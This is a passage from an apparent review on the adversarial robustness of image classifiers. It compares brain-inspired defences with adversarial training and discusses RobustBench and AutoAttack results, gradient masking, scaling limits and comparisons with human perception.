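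Here $I_i$ is the current produced by light, the first term is a leak that pulls the voltage back to its resting level, and the sum is the current from neighbouring cells. The constant $c_m$ sets how quickly the voltage changes. If one cell's voltage is higher than its neighbours', current flows from it to them, which brings their voltages closer together. The simulation runs for 300 milliseconds and passes each cell's peak voltage to an ordinary network.

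Yue and colleagues tested this on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They used a one-step attack of 0.015 per pixel and a 30-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.03. They trained each network twice, once on clean pictures and once on pictures with random pixels turned black or white. The table gives accuracy on the attacked pictures.

| Network behind the filter | One step, clean training | 30 steps, clean training | One step, noisy training | 30 steps, noisy training |
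|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.9% | 47.5% | 75.7% | 83.1% |
| VGG19 | 70.9% | 68.4% | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Inception V3 | 56.0% | 43.6% | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Two other ways of preprocessing the pictures, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels, left accuracy at only about 20% under the one-step attack and 10% under the longer one.

In the last two columns, 30 steps with twice the budget did less damage than a single step to two of the three networks. This is a warning sign, because a strong attack on the whole system shouldn't do less damage than a weaker one. The attack didn't target the whole system, because the team computed the perturbations without the filter and applied the filter afterwards.

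Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter as a network with 600 steps through which gradients could pass, and attacked the combined system. The improvement in robustness disappeared. They conclude that the filter probably masks the true gradient.

They also argue that this could still protect people, because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. But an attacker with a good enough model of both could compute how each pixel affects the answer without that feedback. Its absence may limit how the retina learns, and it may be one reason why nobody can easily attack a person, but it doesn't make harmful perturbations any rarer.

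### Uneven sampling, eye movements and feedback

Yue and colleagues describe an early defence modelled on the eye's sharp central vision. It gave the network only the object, removing the background and any perturbation in it. An attacker who knows which region the network will use can still put the whole perturbation there.

Blur away from the centre of gaze doesn't seem to be enough to protect networks either, at least against large perturbations, because Elsayed and colleagues simulated it and still fooled all ten of their networks. The blur might help against smaller perturbations.

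Eye movements could help because each glance samples the picture differently, so a perturbation that works on one glance might fail on the next. But an attacker can search for a perturbation that works on average over many glances, much as Veerabadran and colleagues optimised theirs to survive rotation, shifting and shrinking. Giving people time for several glances also didn't make them harder to fool in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments.

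It is just as hard to attribute robustness to feedback. An attacker can rewrite a network with feedback loops as a longer network without them, with one set of layers for each pass, and compute the gradient as usual. The loops in the 600-step version of the retinal filter, for example, didn't stop the attack. Feedback could still make a system more robust if it corrected errors, for instance by comparing early signals with what a recognised object should look like. To test this, experimenters would have to vary the feedback while keeping the training and the number of parameters similar, and attack through every pass.

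### The 1/n spectrum

Some of the most mathematical work concerns how activity varies across a whole population of neurons. Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 in response to natural pictures and ranked the independent directions in which the activity varied, starting with the largest. The variance of the $n$th direction was roughly proportional to $1/n$. More generally, if it falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, their theory requires

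$$\alpha>1+\frac{2}{d}$$

for the responses to change smoothly as the picture changes, where $d$ is the number of dimensions along which the pictures vary.

The condition above follows from a rough argument. Later directions carry finer distinctions between pictures. If the first $n$ directions divide each of the $d$ dimensions into about $n^{1/d}$ steps, the $n$th response changes about $n^{1/d}$ times as fast as the first, relative to its size. It therefore contributes about $n^{-\alpha}\times n^{2/d}$ to the squared sensitivity. The total stays finite only if the combined power of $n$, $-\alpha + 2/d$, is below −1. For pictures with 20 dimensions, $\alpha$ would have to exceed 1.1.

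Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, imposed the 1/n pattern on networks that recognised handwritten digits. They added a penalty to the loss when the variances differed from $1/n$, and an extra penalty when the variances fell too slowly. A network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units became significantly more robust to both the one-step attack and 40 steps of projected gradient descent.

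In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, imposing the pattern on only the last hidden layer had no effect on robustness, but imposing it on all three improved it. When the team forced the variances in the second layer to be equal, the network became more fragile, and imposing the pattern on the last layer didn't restore its robustness. In a convolutional network, also with three hidden layers, imposing the pattern on the last layer was enough to improve robustness.

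This is direct evidence that changing the spectrum can change robustness, at least on digits. But a network doesn't need the $1/n$ pattern to be robust. Nassar and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and these were more robust still, although their variances didn't follow $1/n$. The attacks went through the whole network, but they all used gradients, so an attack without gradients would be a useful check on both results.

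The evidence from photographs is weaker. Kong and colleagues analysed 166 neurons in macaque V1 and found an exponent close to 1, as in mice. Robustly trained networks had slightly higher exponents than standard networks of the same architecture, but these were still far below 1. Across 40 ImageNet networks, the correlation between the exponent and accuracy under attack was only 0.36, and it wasn't reliable when the team changed how they matched the networks to the neurons.

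### Training networks to match monkey recordings

Instead of choosing one property to copy, a researcher can train a network to reproduce the activity of real neurons and hope that it picks up whatever makes them robust. The network then has two goals:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda L_{\text{match}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for classifying objects. The second grows as the activity in a chosen layer becomes less like the recordings, and $\lambda$ sets how much the match counts.

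In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) trained a network to match recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT). The training made a late stage of the network more similar to IT, including for animals and pictures not used in training. It also made the network more robust to adversarial attacks and its answers more like people's. The method adds no noise or filter that could hide the gradient, though training can mask gradients in less obvious ways.

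IT may also limit what this approach can achieve. Guo and colleagues found single sites in IT slightly more sensitive than the units of robustly trained networks, so copying the responses of individual neurons shouldn't be expected to beat adversarial training. The copy would lack any further protection that comes from how the brain combines those responses.

Better robustness after this kind of training also doesn't prove that the network learned something specific to brains, because an extra training goal can make a network smoother regardless of what the goal is. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) review earlier examples in *Monkey upload*. Zhe Li and colleagues trained a network to match responses from mouse V1 and reported better resistance to random noise and adversarial attacks. Callie Federer and colleagues then used V1 recordings in a similar way and found that this improved accuracy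 and resistance to wrong training labels. They got comparable improvements with random data that had similar statistics.

Jain and colleagues trained a small network to match recordings from V1, V4 and IT at the same time. They tested it on 19 kinds of ordinary image damage but not on adversarial attacks. The best of their three similarity measures significantly improved robustness to four kinds of damage (fog, frost, and changes in contrast and saturation). The network classified only about 45% of clean CIFAR-100 pictures correctly, so the results may not carry over to more capable networks.

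As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that pictures and responses no longer matched. With the best measure, the correctly paired recordings gave better results than the shuffled ones on 9 of the 19 kinds of damage, which suggests the network learned something from the actual responses. But such a gap can also arise because shuffled recordings make the network worse. With another measure, the correct recordings gave no significant improvement over training without recordings, while the shuffled ones gave much worse results.

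### Blurred vision in infancy and experience with noise

Human vision also differs from a network's in how it develops. Infants see poorly at first because their retinas are immature, so the visual cortex starts learning from blurred images that gradually sharpen. Kong and colleagues note that networks trained to recognise faces in blurred pictures learn filters for lower frequencies. They propose testing whether training on a sequence from blurred to sharp pictures would also improve adversarial robustness, but didn't try it. The sequence might not help, since removing high-frequency filters from the V1 simulation made attacks more successful.

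There is better evidence that experience helps with ordinary noise. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, trained people and six networks on 800 noisy pictures of objects. Before training, people could recognise objects in much heavier noise than the networks could. Training improved both groups' recognition of new pictures, and afterwards the two groups didn't differ significantly.

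In a second experiment, people practised on noisy pictures of either animals or inanimate objects, and improved only on the kind they had practised. Standard networks trained on one kind improved on both, but networks that had already been trained with moderate noise improved only on the new training kind, as people did. Jang and Tong suggest that adults have already learned general skills for noisy scenes by seeing through rain, snow and dust.

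Experience could therefore explain much of the difference in how well people and networks handle ordinary noise. It probably explains less of the difference under attack, because Ford and colleagues found that training on large amounts of noise improved adversarial robustness only moderately.

### Whether robust networks are more like the brain

Adversarial training also makes networks better at predicting V1 activity, even though it uses no biological data. Across Kong and colleagues' 40 networks, accuracy under attack correlated at 0.77 with how well a network predicted recordings from macaque V1. More robust networks also had a mix of preferred spatial frequencies closer to V1's, with a correlation of 0.54.

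Fourteen of the 40 networks had some form of robust training, so part of the correlation may come from the difference between them and the other 26. That was the case with Feather and colleagues' metamers, where the relationship largely disappeared among adversarially trained networks. A correlation also doesn't measure how much robustness a V1-like layer provides. The VOneNets are a more direct test, and they gained much less robustness to large perturbations than adversarially trained networks did.

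Networks don't seem to become more like the later stages of the visual system, however, when they become more accurate or more robust. Qian and colleagues found that adversarial training didn't bring networks' decisions closer to those based on V4 and IT. They also looked at 43 standard networks and found that the more accurate ones on ImageNet were less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70.

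People and robust networks can also behave very differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for pictures on which two robustly trained networks confidently disagreed. They adjusted the inputs of a generator trained on ImageNet until one network gave a high probability to, say, "lion" and the other to "race car". Their search didn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't have affected it. They made 1,008 such pictures with four networks, and 60 people chose between the two labels with no time limit.

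On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, the four networks predicted individual people's choices correctly 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other people predicted them correctly 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be 50%, because each picture made one network choose the first label and the other choose the second, so every human answer agreed with exactly one of them. It is more informative that people largely agreed with one another on these pictures and that none of the networks was consistently closer to them.

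The comparison is fairer with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because these were still pictures on which robust networks tend to disagree. Even so, the results show that networks can resist small perturbations and still place the boundaries between categories differently from people.

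### How much of human resistance these properties explain

The strongest evidence that a biological property improves adversarial robustness is for variable responses combined with V1-like filters. The attacks accounted for the noise, and part of the benefit remained without the noise. Matching networks to recordings from monkey IT also improved robustness, but without a comparison with shuffled recordings, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the monkey data. The evidence that the 1/n pattern improves robustness comes mainly from handwritten digits, and the benefit of retinal gap junctions disappeared under an adaptive attack.

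The best-supported combination accounts for only a small part of the difference. Dapello, Feather and colleagues compared how well networks kept classes apart at L-infinity budgets of up to 1/255. The V1 networks improved on a standard network, but by less than adversarially trained networks did. On a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, that budget allows an L2 length of at most 1.5, far below the length of about 9 at which Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations began to work on people. If people's resistance extends that far, most of it must come from something these networks don't yet have, or from a combination of properties that nobody has tested.

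## How far adversarial training has narrowed the difference

Adversarial training has made networks far more robust than any property borrowed from biology has. The table follows its progress on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, using scores that RobustBench listed in April 2026. (The first 2019 entry used 7.9/255.)

| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
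| – | Standard | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | A loss that balances clean and attacked pictures | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network and extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |

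Robust accuracy rose by about 22 percentage points between 2017 and 2020 and by about 8 points after that. A network from 2024 still ranked first in April 2026, and it fails on one test picture in four.

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes to CIFAR-10's ten, the training method behind the 2023 entry reached 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy. That was the best result on RobustBench's table for the dataset in April 2026.

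On ImageNet, the usual L-infinity budget is 4/255, half as large, so the scores aren't directly comparable. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) set a record robust accuracy of 71.0% on ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%, using a billion-parameter network and a dataset of a billion images.

### What an AutoAttack score means

RobustBench scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for such benchmarks. The four attacks are:

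1. Projected gradient descent on the usual loss, with a step size that adjusts itself.
2. The same search with a loss that the scale of the network's outputs doesn't affect.
3. Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that takes the picture into another class.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches and keeps the harmful ones, without using gradients.

The second attack deals with a common form of gradient masking. If a network's raw outputs are very large, it gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual loss can round to zero. The alternative loss is a ratio of differences between the outputs $z$. In its untargeted form, it is

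$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the output for the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest outputs. Multiplying every output by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so the attack still has a gradient to follow.

A network gets credit for a picture only if it classifies the picture correctly and all four attacks fail. The score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because all four attacks can miss a perturbation that would fool the network. Adding a fifth attack could lower the score but not raise it.

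AutoAttack can overestimate a network's robust accuracy. One defence, which kept only the most active units in each layer, scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% after repeated runs of Square Attack. Another added a module based on differential equations to an existing robust network and scored 71.28%, but this fell to 64.20% when attackers also tried perturbations made for the original network. A third, MeanSparse, modified the 2024 network in the table and seemed to set a record by raising its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the modification lowered that to 73.10%. *RobustBench*, which presents the ranking, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks for this reason.

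Later attacks have lowered the original result much less. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy in their hardest test, and a very similar network scores 44.04% under AutoAttack. The small drop fits their conjecture that other gradient attacks would do little better than projected gradient descent.

A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy instead. For one small network on the CIFAR-10 table, its developers proved that for 32.24% of test pictures, no perturbation within the budget can change the network's correct answer. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean pictures correctly.

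Even an exact robust accuracy score would apply to only one perturbation budget. Two networks with the same score at 8/255 could differ greatly at 10/255. *Adversarial Frontiers* proposes searching for the smallest successful perturbation for each picture, which gives a curve of accuracy against budget. This curve is closer to what a worst-case comparison with people would need.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

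Clean and robust accuracy have mostly risen together since 2017, but *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds a substantial loss of clean accuracy when it compares robust networks with standard ones of the same or a similar architecture. The joint rise doesn't rule out a trade-off, because the newer networks also had more data and more parameters, and both help on clean pictures too.

How much less accurate the 2024 network is on clean pictures depends on which standard network it is compared with. It is only 1.1 points less accurate than the standard network in the table, but that network is smaller and was trained without synthetic pictures. The best standard networks now classify nearly 100% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, about 6 points more than the 2024 network.

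Engineers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. The first 2019 entry introduced a loss called TRADES, which later networks also use:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the network's probabilities change when someone perturbs the picture. With $\beta=0$ this is standard training, and a larger $\beta$ gives stability more weight.

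Another approach is to combine a standard network with a robust one. One such mixture on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 95.23% and a robust accuracy of 68.06%. The 2023 network in the table, which has the same architecture as the mixture's robust half, scores 93.25% and 70.69%. The mixture is about 2 points more accurate on clean pictures and 2.6 points less accurate under attack.

Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, because it makes the network give up fragile patterns that help classify them. People seem to recognise CIFAR-10 objects well without relying much on those patterns, so the drop in accuracy may be due more to how networks learn than to any limit on vision.

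### A scaling law with a ceiling

The 2024 record comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. To test whether more computing power would be enough to solve the CIFAR-10 benchmark, they trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images.

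They also varied the quality of the pictures, which they measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones and is 0 when the statistics match. The seven sets had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

For pictures of perfect quality, one of their fitted laws is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is now the number of training pictures. The loss $L$ combines performance on clean and attacked pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but neither affects the 0.48.

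Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many pictures. The computation needed for training is proportional to $N\times D$, so halving both terms takes roughly 365 times as much. Each adversarial training step also takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, because the computer has to run a ten-step attack on every batch first.

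Bartoldson and colleagues found that accuracy under attack was close to $1.2575-0.7496L$, where $L$ is the network's loss. With unlimited parameters and perfect data, $L$ would be 0.48 and accuracy would be about 90%, which is also their estimate for people. They estimate that matching human accuracy would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the specialised chips common in 2024. Their best network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

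The ceiling is uncertain. The team also fitted a second formula with a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the same conversion then gives 87%. With synthetic pictures of the quality available to the team, the constants are 0.56 and 0.55, which give about 84%. The paper doesn't report these conversions. All of these figures are extrapolated well beyond any network the team trained, and they assume the same family of networks and the same kind of adversarial training.

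The law does work well at smaller scales. It predicted that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. The team used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more data, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their best network had 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million pictures, counting repeats.

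### Pictures that change class for people too

The ceiling could come from a flaw in the fitted law, or from attacked pictures that are impossible to classify correctly. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team chose one of the ten classes for each attacked picture and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4, a vision-language model, also classified the attacked pictures.

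The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked pictures, roughly 25 points lower than on the clean versions. The team assumed people would get the other 7,371 pictures right, since the network did, and so estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%.

An attacked picture counted as valid if at least two of the four participants (three people and GPT-4) named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 attacked pictures were invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, looks like a dog. In the others, people couldn't make out any object clearly.

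A robust accuracy of 100% is the wrong target on pictures like these, because to be marked correct on the horse, a network would have to give an answer that people looking at the same picture would reject. The next table shows how the scores change when the invalid pictures are excluded.

| | All 10,000 pictures | 9,273 valid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

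Invalid pictures account for only about 7 of the 26 points between the network and a perfect score. On the valid pictures, people are still 17 points ahead. The human score rises partly because the rule removes pictures that people tended to get wrong.

The human figure has other weaknesses. If the 25% drop is in percentage points, the participants also misclassified about 11% of the clean versions. About 3 of the 9.5 points of human error would then be ordinary mistakes on small, unclear pictures rather than effects of the perturbation. The participants were also three colleagues who knew the dataset, which makes them a poor sample of people in general, though each classified 5,258 pictures.

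The agreement between the law's 90% and the people's 90% is suggestive, but the two figures measure different things. The law predicts a network's accuracy against perturbations made for that network, whereas the people saw perturbations made for a network with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, not for human vision. As the team acknowledges, the result doesn't show how people would do if someone could attack them directly. Human accuracy could also depend on which network the perturbations are made for. Gaziv and colleagues showed that robustly trained networks are much better for finding changes that affect people, so perturbations from standard networks would probably leave human accuracy higher, while those from a more human-like network might lower it.

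Invalid pictures are probably rarer in ImageNet tests, although this needs checking. At 224 × 224 pixels, a budget of 4/255 limits a perturbation's L2 length to 6.1, while Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations began to affect people as intended at about 9. ImageNet photographs also contain far more detail than pictures 32 pixels wide.

The same problem may affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker attack they used during training could make a horse look like something between a horse and a dog, while the picture was still labeled "horse". Training on such pictures teaches the network to ignore evidence that people would use. The team suggests removing these pictures, but hasn't tested whether that would raise the limit on robustness.

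### Changes that the training left out

Adversarial training requires specifying which changes to the input the network should ignore. Mądry and colleagues' formula calls this set $S$, and training does not directly teach the network to resist changes outside it.

The set of changes that adversarial training covers can be arbitrary. Turning one pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture from black to white changes the picture by an L2 distance of 1.73. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 changes it by almost the same distance, 1.74. Training with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 covers the second change, but the first exceeds that budget by a factor of 32. A person would give both pictures the same label without having practised on either kind of change.

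Robustness carries over to some extent to kinds of attack not used in training. The billion-parameter ImageNet network was trained only against L-infinity perturbations, but it scored 70.4% under L2 attacks and 46.7% under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. These scores beat the previous best results for such networks by about 14 and 13 points. The budgets for different norms aren't equivalent, so the lower L1 score doesn't by itself measure how much protection was lost.

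*Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. This suggests that a score for one norm can greatly overstate how well a network withstands an attacker who can use another.

Other changes to an image are larger than any small budget allows. Adversarial training reduced accuracy in simulated fog, and it gave no protection against Borji's large changes that hide an object from people while the network still labels it as before. Adding fog to the training set would probably help with fog, but someone would have to anticipate each kind of change.

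Children learn to recognise objects without training on perturbations computed to fool them. Camouflage is perhaps the closest natural equivalent, since evolution favours patterns that predators and prey fail to notice, but it changes an animal's whole appearance instead of slightly altering an otherwise clear view. People's robustness seems to come from ordinary visual experience, the structure of the visual system or both, and it seems to cover many kinds of change at once. Experiments with robustly trained networks have found some of its limits.

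Networks that meet the same robustness target can also classify a picture differently from people. Reznik and colleagues made their ambiguous pictures with four networks, all trained against L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255. That training teaches a network to keep its answer stable when a training picture changes slightly, but it does little to determine where the network places the boundary between a lion and a race car.

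### Size without adversarial training

If ordinary experience is enough to make people robust, training a large enough network on enough ordinary pictures might make it robust too. There is no good evidence that this has happened, although the best-documented tests used models from before 2025.

Training on a very large and varied collection of captioned pictures didn't stop CLIP from responding strongly to patterns that mean nothing to people. Earlier work had already found it vulnerable to adversarial examples, and Salvatore and colleagues show how easily an attacker can control its responses. CLIP gives each pair of picture and caption a similarity score. Photographs of cats typically score about 0.3 with a simple caption like "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. The noise-like pictures they sampled from CLIP's manifold for "a photo of a cat" scored at least 0.6, about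 twice as high as real photographs.

GPT-4's result in the CIFAR-10 study is harder to interpret. It classified 44% of the 2,629 attacked pictures correctly, compared with about 64% for people. But the team didn't report its accuracy on the clean versions, and it may simply have had trouble with pictures only 32 pixels wide. The perturbations were also made for another network, and such tests can make a model look more robust than it is, as happened with Mądry and colleagues' robust network.

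The same problem makes it hard to judge the newest commercial models. Outsiders can't compute gradients through a model whose developer keeps the weights private, so they must rely on attacks transferred from other models or attacks that use only the model's answers. A model that withstands those tests might still fail AutoAttack. Researchers can attack models with public weights directly. A fair test of size would compare versions of such a model trained the same way on increasing amounts of data.

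Theory gives little reason to expect size alone to make a network robust. By Bubeck and Sellke's law, a network must be large to fit its training data smoothly, but a large network won't necessarily do so, and standard training doesn't reward smoothness.

### Multi-resolution ensembles

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to make a classifier stable by design instead of training it on attacks. Their method gives the network several versions of the same picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. An attacker then has to find a perturbation that works at both coarse and fine resolutions and misleads many layers at once. The method loosely resembles the way people see an object from different distances and in several glances.

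Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested versions of their method with and without adversarial training, using all four of AutoAttack's components. Because the method adds random variation to its inputs, they also used a setting designed for random defences. Their detailed tests used 1,024 pictures, giving a standard error of up to about 1.6 percentage points. Their quick tests used 128, giving a standard error of up to 4.4 points.

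Gradient masking is a much bigger concern than sampling error, because the method's randomness and its way of combining predictions could both cause it. AutoAttack wasn't designed for this combination. About three months later, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) challenged the claim of robustness. In 2025, another note reported implementation errors in recent adaptive attacks on such ensembles.

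An attack that exceeds its budget can matter as much as a weak attack, because it makes a defence look worse than it is. It may also make the pictures invalid in the way that Bartoldson and colleagues describe. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table had no entry for the ensemble in April 2026. To settle the dispute, both sides would need to test the same saved network with an adaptive attack and check the size of every perturbation in the final pictures.
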